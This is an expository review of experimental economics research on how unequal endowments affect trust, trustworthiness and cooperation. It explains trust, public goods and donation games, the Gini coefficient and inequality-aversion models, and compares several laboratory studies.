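# Experimental evidence on how inequality affects cooperation and trust in economic games

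## The games, the measures and what theory predicts

Economic games are laboratory tasks in which people make decisions about real money under simple, fixed rules. Experimenters use them to measure how far people will trust a stranger, repay a favour, or pay into something that benefits a whole group. To study inequality, economists, psychologists and biologists have given some players more money than others before play begins and recorded how behaviour changes.

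*The Dynamic Interplay of Inequality and Trust* (Greiner, Ockenfels and Werner, 2007) reviews survey studies in which people in countries with wider income gaps report less trust in each other. This correlation doesn't show whether inequality reduces trust or low trust increases inequality, and unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who is rich, usually at random, so a difference in behaviour between equal and unequal groups has fewer possible explanations.

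### Three games

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced what most researchers now call the trust game. Two strangers each start with an endowment of $10. One of them, the trustor, may send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends. The trustee then decides how much to return, and the game ends. Suppose the trustor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 and now holds $25, while the trustor holds $5. If the trustee returns $8, the trustor ends with $13 and the trustee with $17, so both have gained. If the trustee returns nothing, they end with $5 and $25. Researchers measure trust by the amount or share sent, and trustworthiness by the amount or share returned.

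Berg and his co-authors let each pair play only once and kept every decision anonymous, which ruled out reputation, contracts and the fear of punishment. Even so, only two of the 32 trustors sent nothing, and the average amount sent was $5.16, according to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry in EconPort's online handbook. Among the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. The average trustor lost about 50 cents. The game has since become a standard instrument, and *Trust games*, a meta-analysis, pools 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Procedural details affect the results. For instance, people send less when the experimenter pays out on only some decisions, chosen at random, and trustees return less when the multiplier is lower.

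In the linear public goods game, a group of N players each decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, give the payoff in its usual form:

payoff = (endowment − own contribution) + m × (total contributions of the group)

The marginal per capita return, m, is the amount every member receives for each unit anyone contributes. The game poses a dilemma when m lies between 1/N and 1. For example, if four players have 20 points each and m = 0.4, each point contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor, a loss of 0.6, but produces 1.6 points for the group. Each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if no one contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each.

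When endowments differ, contributions can be compared as absolute amounts or as shares of the endowment, called relative contributions. If a player with 30 points gives 10 and a player with 10 points gives 5, the richer player gives more in absolute terms but less in relative terms, one third of the endowment compared with one half. Much of the disagreement about whether the rich cooperate less arises because some studies report absolute contributions and others report relative ones.

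The donation game is the simplest of the three. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. If c is 1 point and b is 3, two people who each help the other once both end up 2 points better off than if neither had helped, yet in any single encounter the donor does better by refusing. Theorists of reputation favour this game because only one person acts at a time. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, for example, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) model a large population from which a new donor and recipient are repeatedly drawn at random.

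### What the sum sent in a trust game measures

A trustor may send money because she expects a profit, likes giving, does not mind risk, or wants both players to finish with similar sums, so the $5.16 cannot be read simply as an amount of trust. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013), in *Understanding Trust*, use "trust" only for a belief, the probability a person puts on somebody else behaving well, and argue that the sum sent mixes that belief with the sender's preferences.

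EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes an experiment that the economist James Cox designed in 2004 to separate some of these motives. One group played the ordinary trust game. A second group played a version in which the trustee could not return anything, so sending money could not be an act of trust. Still, 19 of 30 trustors sent some. In a third version, the trustors made no decision. Cox gave both players the sums that pairs in the ordinary game had held after the transfer, and the trustees could give some of theirs to the trustors. They had no favour to repay, but 13 of 32 gave something. Trustors and trustees both gave more in the ordinary game, and Cox concluded that people acted out of trust and repayment as well as plain generosity.

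Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the design online with participants in the United States and replicated only half of the original findings. Senders again gave less when receivers could not return anything. But receivers who got their money automatically did not return significantly less than receivers whose partner had chosen to send it. The evidence that part of the sum sent is trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that part of the sum returned is a reward for that trust.

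In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) had the same 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play several games. Trustors sent 45 of their 100 units on average. When the experimenters tripled the gift but allowed no return, people gave 24. Expectations mattered most in explaining how much trustors sent. Personal characteristics and attitude to risk accounted for 15 per cent of the variation. Adding what each trustor expected to get back raised this to 58 per cent, adding generosity in the no-return game instead raised it to 31, and adding both raised it to 62. Yet only 36 per cent of those who sent anything expected to make money. Attitude to risk, measured by choices between a gamble and a sure sum, made no detectable difference, though Ashraf and colleagues report that other studies disagree.

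Concern for equality is the motive that most complicates experiments on inequality, because a rich sender who gives money to a poor receiver may be acting from trust or charity, and the two can't be distinguished by the sum alone. In the version of the trust game that Sapienza and colleagues ran with MBA students in Chicago, the sender started with $50 and the receiver with nothing. A sender who gives up $12.50 keeps $37.50, and the receiver gets three times $12.50, which is also $37.50. Any transfer up to a quarter of the endowment therefore narrows the gap even if nothing comes back. Consistent with a charitable motive for these smaller transfers, the students' expectations about the receiver correlated with the sum they sent only among those who sent more than a quarter. The problem disappears with equal endowments, because the first dollar sent already leaves the sender with less than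 the receiver.

### Measuring inequality

Experimenters usually describe the inequality in a group with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. It equals half the average gap between two members drawn at random (allowing the same person to be drawn twice), divided by the average holding. In the unequal condition of Greiner and colleagues, half the group has 200 points and the other half has 800, so the average holding is 500. Two random draws pick one rich and one poor member half the time, with a gap of 600, and otherwise there is no gap, so the average gap is 300. Half of that is 150, which divided by 500 gives a Gini of 0.3.

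With only two classes, the Gini coefficient is simply the rich class's share of the money minus its share of the people. Here that is 80 per cent minus 50 per cent, or 0.3 again. If one person in ten owns everything, the coefficient is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Very different distributions can have the same coefficient. For example, a group in which a tenth of the members hold 40 per cent of the money also has a Gini of 0.3.

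A Gini can describe endowments or final payoffs, and a game with more equal endowments can end with less equal payoffs. Suppose both players in a trust game start with $10, and the trustor sends $5, which is tripled, and gets nothing back. The trustor ends with $5 and the trustee with $25, so the Gini rises from 0 to about 0.33. If the trustor instead starts with $20 and the trustee with nothing, the same choices leave each with $15, and the Gini falls from 0.5 to 0. In repeated games, the distinction between endowments and payoffs is less clear when experimenters let the payoffs of one round become the endowments of the next.

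The source of the inequality also matters. When the experimenter assigns endowments at random, rich and poor players do not differ systematically in anything else. Outside the laboratory, as Suchon and Théroude point out, rich and poor people may also differ in how much they care about others, and people who live amid great inequality may differ from people who do not, so survey-based studies of whether inequality makes the rich less generous have reached conflicting answers. Inequality outside the laboratory can also affect how people play when their endowments are equal. In an experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, every trustor had 100 units, but white South African trustors sent 52 on average and non-white South Africans sent 33. The researchers link this gap to the country's history of discrimination.

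### Self-interest

If every player cares only about their own earnings and knows the others do too, a trustee in a single anonymous game returns nothing, because she gains nothing by returning money. The trustor foresees this and sends nothing. In a public goods game with m below 1, each player contributes nothing, and in a single donation game nobody helps. These predictions don't depend on endowments, so under this theory inequality should have no effect.

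The record of this theory is mixed, but better than its reputation suggests. It fails to predict the behaviour of the trustors described above. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected a dozen sets of results from repeated public goods games, covering 1,042 people, and found that 73 per cent contributed nothing in the final round. A later review by Fehr puts purely self-interested people in the minority.

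### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people will give up money to reduce the difference between their own payoff and other people's. For a player who earns x while a partner earns y, they write the player's satisfaction as

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − g × max(x − y, 0)

The weight a measures how much the player minds being behind, and g measures how much she minds being ahead (the original uses α and β). At most one penalty applies at a time. In a larger group, the player compares herself with each other player separately and averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so g is never larger than a. They also assume that g lies between 0 and 1. A person with g = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they consider implausible.

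When this person is the trustee and is ahead, returning a dollar costs her a dollar but closes the gap by two, because the trustor gains the dollar she loses. Returning it is worthwhile if 2g > 1, or g > 0.5. In that case she returns money until the payoffs are equal. She stops there because any further dollar would cost her money and also put her behind. If g is below 0.5, she returns nothing.

The amount the trustee must return to equalise payoffs depends on the endowments. Suppose the trustor sends 5, which becomes 15. If both players started with 10, the trustor now holds 5 and the trustee 25, and a return of 10 leaves each with 15. If the trustor started with 20 and the trustee with 0, each now holds 15, so payoffs are equal without any return.

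| Trustor's endowment | Trustee's endowment | Holdings after 5 is sent and tripled | Return that equalises payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 and 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 and 25 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 and 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 and 15 | 0 |

The trustor sends 5 in every row, but an inequality-averse trustee returns less the poorer she was at the start. This prediction is testable, but it means that poorer trustees look untrustworthy when they are only declining to widen a gap.

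The theory is less helpful for trustors. If a purely selfish trustor is certain of facing a trustee with g above 0.5, every dollar sent brings two back when endowments are equal. With endowments of 20 and 0, the first five dollars bring nothing back and each dollar after that brings two, so the trustor breaks even only on sending 10. Such a trustor has less reason to send small sums to a poor partner. But a rich trustor who is inequality averse has a reason to send money even if she expects no return. Each dollar costs her one and shrinks the gap by four, so it is worth sending if her g exceeds 0.25, up to the point where both hold 15. That motive is absent when endowments are equal. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the net result depends on how many people of each kind take part. Greiner and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion yields no clear prediction about whether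 unequal endowments raise or lower trust.

Fehr and Schmidt estimated g from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have a g of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25 and 40 per cent have 0.6. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for g. People seem to dislike inequality in both directions, but dislike being behind more. The average g is well below the 0.5 at which a trustee starts returning money, so if the function is right, returns come from a minority who strongly dislike being ahead.

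The function also implies that people either go all the way to equality or do nothing. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute this for dictator games, where one person divides a sum with another. In one experiment they cite, about 20 per cent of people gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half, and 60 per cent gave something in between. To account for this, they let the discomfort of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the lead, so that people stop part of the way. With this change the theory fits the data but loses its precise numerical predictions, although the direction of its trust-game prediction stays the same.

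In a public goods game, a contributor loses 1 − m on every point contributed and can gain at most g from reduced inequality. Contributing nothing is therefore the best choice for anyone whose m + g is below 1, whatever the others do. With m = 0.4, this applies to everyone whose g is below 0.6. People whose m + g is higher still dislike being exploited. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that in a group of four with m = 0.5, one member who is sure to give nothing is enough to make the others give nothing too. On their assumed distribution, only 2.56 per cent of groups would have no such member.

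When endowments are unequal, inequality aversion implies that richer players will contribute a larger share of their endowment. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so payoffs are equal only if everyone keeps the same amount. For that to happen, a player with 30 points must contribute 20 more than a player with 10. If the poorer player gives 5 points (50 per cent), the richer one should give 25 (83 per cent).

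### Conditional cooperation

A conditional cooperator contributes if others do. Researchers usually identify such people by asking them what they would do at each possible level of contribution by the others. In one of the games the Chicago MBA students played, eight people each held $50 and could contribute all of it or none. Every student stated in advance whether they would contribute if none of the others did, if one did, and so on up to seven. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of the original experiment of this type, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, and free-riding was frequent.

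The mixture of conditional cooperators and a minority who give nothing explains why contributions typically start well above zero and then decline over repeated rounds, a pattern the self-interest theory cannot explain. The conditional cooperators give at first, then cut back when they notice that the minority gives nothing.

In unequal groups, contributions depend on whether people match shares or absolute amounts. In the example above, if a poor player gives 5 out of 10, a rich player who matches shares gives 15 out of 30. They keep 5 and 15, so the gap between their payoffs is 10. A rich player who matches absolute amounts gives only 5, a smaller share than the poor player gives, and the original gap of 20 remains. An inequality-averse rich player would give enough to close the gap. The two theories therefore predict different contributions from the rich, and the pooled data from 24 experiments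 that Suchon and Théroude assembled allow a test between them.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you earlier. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* traces the idea to Trivers in 1971 and Axelrod in 1984, and to what Axelrod called the "shadow of the future", the probability that two individuals will meet again. In a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, where both players act as donor in every round, each earns 2 points a round if both help. A player who refuses once gains 3 in that round and, if the partner never helps again, nothing afterwards. If the probability of another round is always w, steady mutual help earns each player an expected total of 2/(1 − w), which exceeds 3 when w is greater than c/b, or one third. Even selfish players can then gain more by cooperating.

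A one-shot trust game has no such future, but a trustee may still repay kindness for its own sake. This motive is easy to confuse with inequality aversion, because either could explain why trustees tend to return a larger fraction of what they receive when they receive more. Researchers have often read that pattern as gratitude, but in a game where the trustee starts with nothing, someone who only wants equal payoffs must also return a larger fraction as the transfer grows. Ashraf and colleagues used a dictator game to measure each trustee's taste for equality, and the apparent effect of gratitude vanished when they controlled for it. Unequal endowments separate the two motives more cleanly. In the last row of the table above, a trustee who returns anything makes herself poorer than her partner, which a wish for equal payoffs cannot explain.

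Indirect reciprocity extends the idea to people who may never meet again. When one person helps another, third parties who learn of it treat the helper better. In the simplest models, everyone has a public reputation that is either good or bad. An action rule specifies what a donor does based on these reputations, such as helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. An assessment rule determines the donor's new reputation from his action and, in more elaborate versions, from the recipient's reputation and his own. Glynatsi and colleagues test whether such a pair of rules can last by comparing the long-run value of a good reputation with the cost of keeping it. With c = 1 and b = 3, a donor should help in order to keep a good reputation if it brings, on balance, more than a third of one extra act of help.

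Neither form of reciprocity specifies how to account for wealth. A gift of 5 helps the recipient equally whether the giver has 20 or 10, but it takes a quarter of the richer giver's endowment and half of the poorer giver's. People might reward either the benefit or the sacrifice. If they reward the benefit, the rich can earn a good reputation by giving up a smaller share of what they have. An assessment rule that considers only whether the donor helped will also give a bad reputation to someone who wanted to help but had nothing to give.

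## One-shot trust games with unequal endowments

Inequality aversion predicts that poorer trustees will return less in one-shot trust games with unequal endowments, but it doesn't clearly predict whether trustors will send more or less. Experiments on these questions have produced conflicting results.

### Unequal show-up payments

In *Induced heterogeneity in trust experiments*, Anderson, Mellor and Milyo (2006) created inequality by varying the fixed sum each participant received for turning up, without changing the game. Their working paper, *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Inequality and Relative Deprivation* (2005), sets out the design and full results.

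The participants were 96 undergraduates in 12 sessions of eight, half of them trustors and half trustees. They kept their roles for 30 rounds and played each round with a randomly drawn partner, so the same two people could be paired several times without knowing it. Both players began every round with $10, but the trustee could return money only from the tripled sum. The show-up payments changed every ten rounds and always averaged $7.50.

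| Distribution | Show-up payments to the eight players |
|---|---|
| Equal | eight of $7.50 |
| Symmetric | three of $10, two of $7.50, three of $5 |
| Skewed | one of $20, four of $7, three of $4 |

Players could not send or return any of their show-up payment. In half the sessions, the experimenters announced the eight payment amounts but told each player only which one was hers. In the other half, they drew names from a container in front of everyone and awarded the largest payment first. The instructions describe each partner only as someone drawn at random from the room, so players apparently knew their own rank but not whether their current partner was richer or poorer.

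In the private sessions, trustors sent an average of $4.99 under equal payments, $4.04 under the symmetric distribution and $4.19 under the skewed one. In the public sessions, they sent $5.41, $5.27 and $5.92. The private averages did not differ significantly in simple tests, but regressions comparing each trustor's transfers across rounds showed that trustors sent less under both unequal distributions. This effect appeared only in the private sessions. Each extra dollar of a trustor's own payment lowered her transfer by about 9 cents in the private sessions and raised it by about 8 cents in the public ones. Anderson and colleagues suggest that winning a large sum in public may shame people into sending more. The evidence for this is weak, because only six people in each half of the experiment ever received the $20 payment, and some of them were trustees.

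Trustees returned 35.5 per cent of the tripled sum on average, and the distribution of payments made little difference, with averages of 31 to 35 per cent in the private sessions and 36 to 39 per cent in the public ones. In one regression on the public sessions, trustees whose payments were low compared with other people's returned significantly less. The working paper describes this as a strong influence on trustworthiness, which overstates the result, because the same regression includes separate terms for the size of the payment and for the skewed distribution, and these nearly cancel the effect of being deprived. When the terms are added together, a trustee with $4 returns only about 2 percentage points less than under equal payments, while a trustee with $20 returns about 16 points less.

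In the published version, Anderson and colleagues conclude that inequality had no consistent effect on either role.

### Guilt aversion against inequality aversion

Stringhi (2026) found a large effect in both roles, using a game in which the trustor either stays out or trusts. If she trusts, the trustee either shares or takes. The treatment doubles all of the trustor's payoffs and leaves the trustee's unchanged.

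| Outcome | Control (trustor, trustee) | Treatment (trustor, trustee) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stays out | €4, €4 | €8, €4 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee shares | €8, €8 | €16, €8 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee takes | €0, €11 | €0, €11 |

The purpose was to separate inequality aversion from guilt aversion, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg formalized in 2007. A guilt-averse person dislikes letting others down, and her guilt is proportional to how much less the other player received than he expected. Both theories explain why a trustee might share, so ordinary trust games cannot distinguish between them.

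Earlier researchers studied beliefs instead, as Stringhi (2024) recounts in *Guilt and Fairness*. In 2006, Charness and Dufwenberg found that people cooperated more when players could exchange messages beforehand, and that this was associated with higher expectations. They attributed the effect to guilt. Vanberg then varied promises and expectations separately and concluded in 2008 that people keep a promise for its own sake. Later experiments have supported both explanations. Changing the trustor's payoffs avoids this dispute because the two theories predict opposite responses to the change.

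If a guilt-averse trustee believes that the trustor puts probability p on sharing, then she expects 8p euros in the control and 16p in the treatment, and loses all of it if he takes. Taking earns him an extra €3 in both conditions. If k measures the strength of his guilt, he shares when 8pk is greater than 3 in the control, or when 16pk is greater than 3 in the treatment. A selfish trustor trusts only if p is at least one half, since otherwise she expects more from staying out. The threshold that k must exceed for him to share is therefore between 0.375 and 0.75 in the control, and between about 0.19 and 0.375 in the treatment. For any beliefs within those limits, the treatment should produce at least as much sharing as the control.

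Inequality aversion predicts the reverse. As before, a is the dislike of being behind and g is the dislike of being ahead. In the control, sharing is worth 8 to the trustee and taking is worth 11 − 11g, so he shares if g exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27. In the treatment, sharing puts him €8 behind and is worth only 8 − 8a, so he shares only if 11g exceeds 3 + 8a. If he minds being behind at least as much as being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, no g below 1 is large enough. Under the distribution of preferences they proposed, 40 per cent of trustees would share in the control and none would share in the treatment.

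Stringhi recruited 128 students at Bocconi University and ran four sessions of each condition, with 32 trustors and 32 trustees per condition. Each person played eight rounds, always with a new partner, and learned the outcome after each round. The two players decided at the same time, so the trustee chose what he would do if his partner trusted him. Trustors also estimated how many of the eight trustees in their session would share, and trustees guessed their partner's estimate. A correct answer earned 50 cents.

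| Average over eight rounds | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors who trusted | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Trustees who shared | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trustors' estimate of sharing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trustees' guess at that estimate | 0.35 | 0.20 |

All four changes go in the direction that inequality aversion predicts, and all are statistically significant. Players in the same session influence one another, which can cause such tests to overstate significance, but the result also holds in a stricter test that treats each session as a single observation. Every control session had more trusting and more sharing than any treatment session. With four sessions in each group, chance alone would produce such a complete separation in the predicted direction once in 70 times.

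The effect on trustworthiness appeared in the first round, before participants had learned anything about each other's behaviour. In the control, 14 of 32 trustees shared, compared with 5 of 32 in the treatment. The effect on trust was less clear in that round, with 11 trustors trusting in the control and 6 in the treatment. Trustors did not foresee that fewer trustees would share in the treatment. In the first round they estimated, on average, that 2.1 of eight trustees would share in the control and 2.5 in the treatment, and the treatment group became the more pessimistic only later. This fits poorly with Stringhi's explanation that trustors stay out because they anticipate their partners' dislike of inequality, since they seem to have learned about it by losing money.

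In *Why Inequality Makes Cooperation Harder*, the Prague University of Economics and Business' account of the experiment, Stringhi argues that people "primarily react to the outcome no longer being perceived as fair". The experiment shows that guilt was not the main influence on the average trustee, but some of its data fit neither guilt aversion nor inequality aversion well. Trustees in the treatment chose to share a fifth of the time, which the standard form of inequality aversion rules out. Sharing cost the trustee €3 and gave the trustor €16, so plain generosity may explain it. Trustees who thought their partner expected sharing were also more likely to share, with a correlation of 0.45. Guilt aversion predicts this and inequality aversion does not, although people who intend to share may simply assume that others expect it.

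After the paid rounds, Stringhi gave everyone eight hypothetical games in which the trustor's payoffs were between 1 and 2.5 times their original size. Of the 64 trustees, nine switched from sharing to taking as the payoff gap grew, as inequality aversion predicts, and one switched the other way. Another 25 always took and seven always shared. On this evidence, a fairly small group of trustees responds to inequality, and the rest behave much the same regardless of it.

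### Trustees who disregard endowments

Stringhi's trustees had to either share or take, whereas trustees in an ordinary trust game can return any amount. The evidence for inequality aversion is much weaker in the ordinary game. Rodriguez-Lara (2018), in *No evidence of inequality aversion in the investment game* ("investment game" is another name for the trust game), observed the same trustees under different distributions of endowments. Inequality aversion predicts that trustees will return less to richer trustors, but their behaviour was consistent across the distributions.

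Calabuig, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Carry a big stick, or no stick at all*, reached the same conclusion, though not quite independently, since Rodriguez-Lara was one of the four authors. They gave 96 students at the University of Valencia endowments of 10 or 40 points, and both players always knew both endowments. Each student played all four endowment combinations, once without a punishment stage and once with one, and never had the same partner twice within either part.

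Without punishment, trustees returned about 72 per cent of the sum the trustor had sent, or 24 per cent of the tripled sum, so trustors lost money on average. The fraction returned did not vary significantly with the endowments. Even when the trustor started with 40 points and the trustee with 10, trustees who received something returned 66 per cent of the original transfer.

This is far from equalising payoffs. If a trustor with 40 points sends 8, she has 32 left and the trustee has 34. Returning one point would make them equal, but a return of 66 per cent, or about five points, leaves the trustee clearly poorer. Calabuig and colleagues suggest that trustees do not feel responsible for endowments the experimenter handed out, and that they consider only the money the transfer produced and return a fraction of it.

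The amounts that trustors sent did depend on endowments, but mainly on their own.

| Trustor's endowment | Trustee's endowment | Share sent, no punishment | Average sum sent, no punishment | Share sent, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24.3% | 2.4 | 21.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 26.6% | 2.7 | 25.8% |
| 40 | 10 | 11.2% | 4.5 | 19.9% |
| 40 | 40 | 15.1% | 6.0 | 14.1% |

Without punishment, trustors with 40 points sent a larger sum but a smaller share of their points than trustors with 10. On average, trustors sent slightly more to rich trustees than to poor ones, the opposite of what inequality aversion implies, but neither difference is significant.

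### Punishment by richer and poorer trustors

In the punishment stage, the trustor saw what each player held and could then pay to reduce the trustee's payoff. Each point she spent destroyed three of his, so a richer trustor could do more damage. In the example above, where she has 32 points left and the trustee has 34, she can wipe out his payoff by spending about 11. If she instead starts with 10 points to his 40, sends 3 and gets nothing back, she has 7 left and can destroy at most 21 of his 49.

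Punishment raised trust only when the trustor was the richer player. These trustors, who had the most power to punish, raised their average transfer from 11.2 to 19.9 per cent of their endowment, while transfers in the other three combinations did not change significantly. Trustees returned more under the threat of punishment except when the trustor was richer, where the share of the transfer they returned went from 66 to 71 per cent, which was not a significant change. Calabuig and colleagues propose that these trustees attributed the larger transfers to the threat and so felt less obliged to repay them.

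The result for trust depends on whether a session began with or without punishment. In sessions that began with it, richer trustors sent 26.9 per cent while they could punish and 7.7 per cent once they no longer could. In sessions that began without it, gaining the power to punish made no significant difference. Judging by the overall averages, transfers in these sessions appear to have fallen slightly, from about 15 to 13 per cent. But transfers tended to decline as a session went on, which would hide a rise in the second half, so the comparison that pools both orders is probably the fairest.

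After counting the points that both players lost, punishment also reduced total earnings in every combination except the one with a richer trustor. There, the extra trust roughly offset the loss.

### Varying both income and relative standing

Raising a player's endowment above her partner's makes her richer both in absolute terms and relative to her partner. Samson (2018), in *Trust as a mechanism of system justification*, separated these two changes by testing all four combinations of higher and lower endowments for the player and the partner. The first study used 120 students and endowments of 5 or 10 units. The second used an online panel in Poland, with 174 people in the final sample and endowments of 10 or 20. In both studies, a computer program played the partner.

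Samson measured trust as the percentage of her current money that a player sent, and combined trustors and trustees in a single average.

| Player's endowment | Partner's endowment | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Higher | Lower | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Lower | Higher | 57.3% | 49.9% |
| Lower | Lower | 42.7% | 44.6% |

In the first study, both rich and poor players sent a larger percentage to rich partners. In the second, this preference was significant only among rich players. Rich and poor players behaved alike when their partner had the same endowment as they did, so Samson attributes the differences to relative standing rather than to the size of the endowment.

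Samson attributes both preferences to system justification, the theory in social psychology that people want to believe the social arrangements they depend on are fair. Such a belief would lead both the poor and the rich to favour the rich. In the second study, both preferences appeared among the participants who most strongly regarded economic inequality as legitimate, though the difference between participants was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). In the third study, with another 120 students, some players received an endowment that contradicted their performance in an earlier task. Poor players then sent 50 per cent to richer partners, compared with 63 per cent when endowments matched performance.

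Trustees may appear to favour the rich simply because they received more from them, since trustees generally return a larger fraction when they receive more. In the first study, the program always sent half its endowment, so a trustee received 15 units after tripling from a rich partner and 7.5 from a poor one. In the second study, the program sent everything it had, so rich partners again sent more. The larger transfers cannot explain the behaviour of trustors, who decided before receiving anything, but Samson does not report their averages separately. Although the pattern did not differ significantly between the roles, only a large difference would have been detectable with about 15 people per role in each combination. The online participants also earned the same reward whatever they decided.

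The earlier experiments that Samson reviews had conflicting results. Lei and Vesely found that rich players favoured rich partners while poor players made no distinction, whereas Smith found that poor players favoured rich partners and rich players made no distinction.

### Why the results on trust differ

The size of the gap does not explain much of the difference between these results. In Anderson and colleagues' skewed distribution, the Gini coefficient of the show-up payments was 0.28, but everyone also had $10 to play with, and including that money lowers it to 0.12. Participants may have found it easy to ignore such a small gap when they did not know their partner's wealth. Yet Stringhi and Samson each found effects with two-to-one gaps, which amount to a Gini of only 0.17 within each pair. Calabuig and colleagues used a four-to-one gap, a Gini of 0.3, and found that the partner's wealth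 made no significant difference to trust. Xu (2023) points out in *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital* that all these gaps are small by the standards of real economies. A null result in the laboratory therefore does not show that larger inequalities are harmless.

The experiments agree more closely on the effect of making only the trustor richer. In the Valencia experiment, raising the trustor's endowment from 10 to 40 while the trustee's stayed at 10 cut the share she sent from 24 to 11 per cent. In Stringhi's game, doubling the trustor's payoffs cut the frequency of trusting from 34 to 14 per cent. Samson's averages, which combine both roles, also fall, but less steeply.

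Such a fall in trust could come from inequality or from having more to lose, and only a condition in which both players are rich can separate the two explanations. In Valencia, trustors in pairs with 40 points each sent 15 per cent, so most of the fall occurred without inequality. Samson found no such effect of stakes with endowments that differed by a factor of two. Stringhi had no condition in which both players' payoffs doubled, so the fall in trust there may partly reflect a reluctance to risk €8 instead of €4.

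Binary choices make the fall in trust look larger. Richer trustors in Valencia sent a smaller share but nearly twice as many points, whereas Stringhi's trustors could not compromise in this way. Someone willing to risk €3 of her €8 had to stay out and was counted as not trusting. The frequency of trusting fell by 59 per cent, but the average sum at risk per trustor fell by 18 per cent, from about €1.38 in the control to €1.13 in the treatment.

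The combined measure and the computer's larger gifts are more likely than small samples to explain the disagreement over whether poor players trust rich partners more. In the Valencia data, the regression estimate of the difference for a trustor with 10 points is close to zero, with a 95 per cent range of about 7 percentage points either way. This range excludes a difference as large as the 15 percentage points in Samson's first study.

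### Why the results on trustworthiness differ

Results differ mostly for poor trustees paired with rich trustors. In Stringhi's game, these trustees shared less than half as often as trustees in equal pairs, but in Calabuig and colleagues' experiment, they returned about the usual fraction.

The cost of sharing does not explain this. In an ordinary trust game, a trustee gives up one point for each point his partner gains. In the binary treatment, a trustee who shared gave up €3 and his partner gained €16, twice as much as in the control. If anything, these terms should have made sharing more common.

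How players encountered the inequality may matter more. Anderson and colleagues made unequal payments outside the game, so players could not send or return them. The Valencia endowments were part of the game and trustors could send them, but trustees could still follow a simple rule, such as returning a quarter of what they received, without considering who had started with what. Stringhi's participants saw a table of final payoffs, in which sharing meant €16 for one player and €8 for the other. People may overlook inequality that existed before they acted but object to inequality that their own choice would produce, which would fit all three results. Presenting the same payoffs once as a table of outcomes and once as endowments followed by transfers would test this directly.

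The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the null result is imprecise. Trustees who receive nothing have nothing to return, so Calabuig and colleagues' regression on returns uses only 153 decisions. They estimate that raising the trustor's endowment to 40 points, when the trustee has 10 and there is no punishment, lowers the share of the sum sent that is returned by 11 percentage points. The 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 63 points to a rise of about 41. Since trustees returned 72 per cent on average, the data are compatible with no effect but also with a fall of more than half, as large as the one in the binary game.

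## Trust when a partner's wealth comes from luck or effort

In the experiments with fixed endowments, players learned how much each of them had but had little reason to think about where the money came from. Outside the laboratory, people often know whether someone earned, inherited or won her money, and may treat her differently as a result. Several experimenters have therefore changed how players get their endowments.

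### A random gain for the trustee

In *When the rich do (not) trust the (newly) rich*, Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) ran a trust game with 408 students at Chapman University in California. Each pair played once. The trustor always had 21 points, worth 50 cents each, and the trustee had either 7 or 21.

In 105 pairs, the trustee had this endowment from the start. In the other 99, every trustee started with 7 points, and the experimenter rolled a die in front of the trustor before she decided how much to send. An odd number gave her trustee another 14 points, for a total of 21, and an even number gave him nothing. The trustor wrote the result on a card that went to the trustee, so both players knew it.

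Two kinds of trustee thus have 21 points, the same as their trustors. A difference between these two kinds cannot come from inequality, so it suggests that the die matters. Comparing trustees who have 7 points with those who have 21, either with or without the die, shows the effect of inequality.

| Trustee's endowment | How he came to have it | Average sum sent | Average share of tripled sum returned |
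|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | From the start | 11.13 | 32% |
| 7 | From the start | 9.15 | 23% |
| 21 | Raised from 7 by the die | 7.80 | 43% |
| 7 | Left at 7 by the die | 8.42 | 21% |

Trustees who were poorer than their trustor returned less, both without the die (23 against 32 per cent, p = 0.028) and with it (21 against 43 per cent, p < 0.001). Inequality aversion predicts this difference, but trustees returned much less than was needed to equalise payoffs. At the average rates without the die, after a transfer of 9 points, a trustee with 21 points would return about 9, while equal payoffs would require 18. A trustee with 7 would return about 6, while equal payoffs would require 11.

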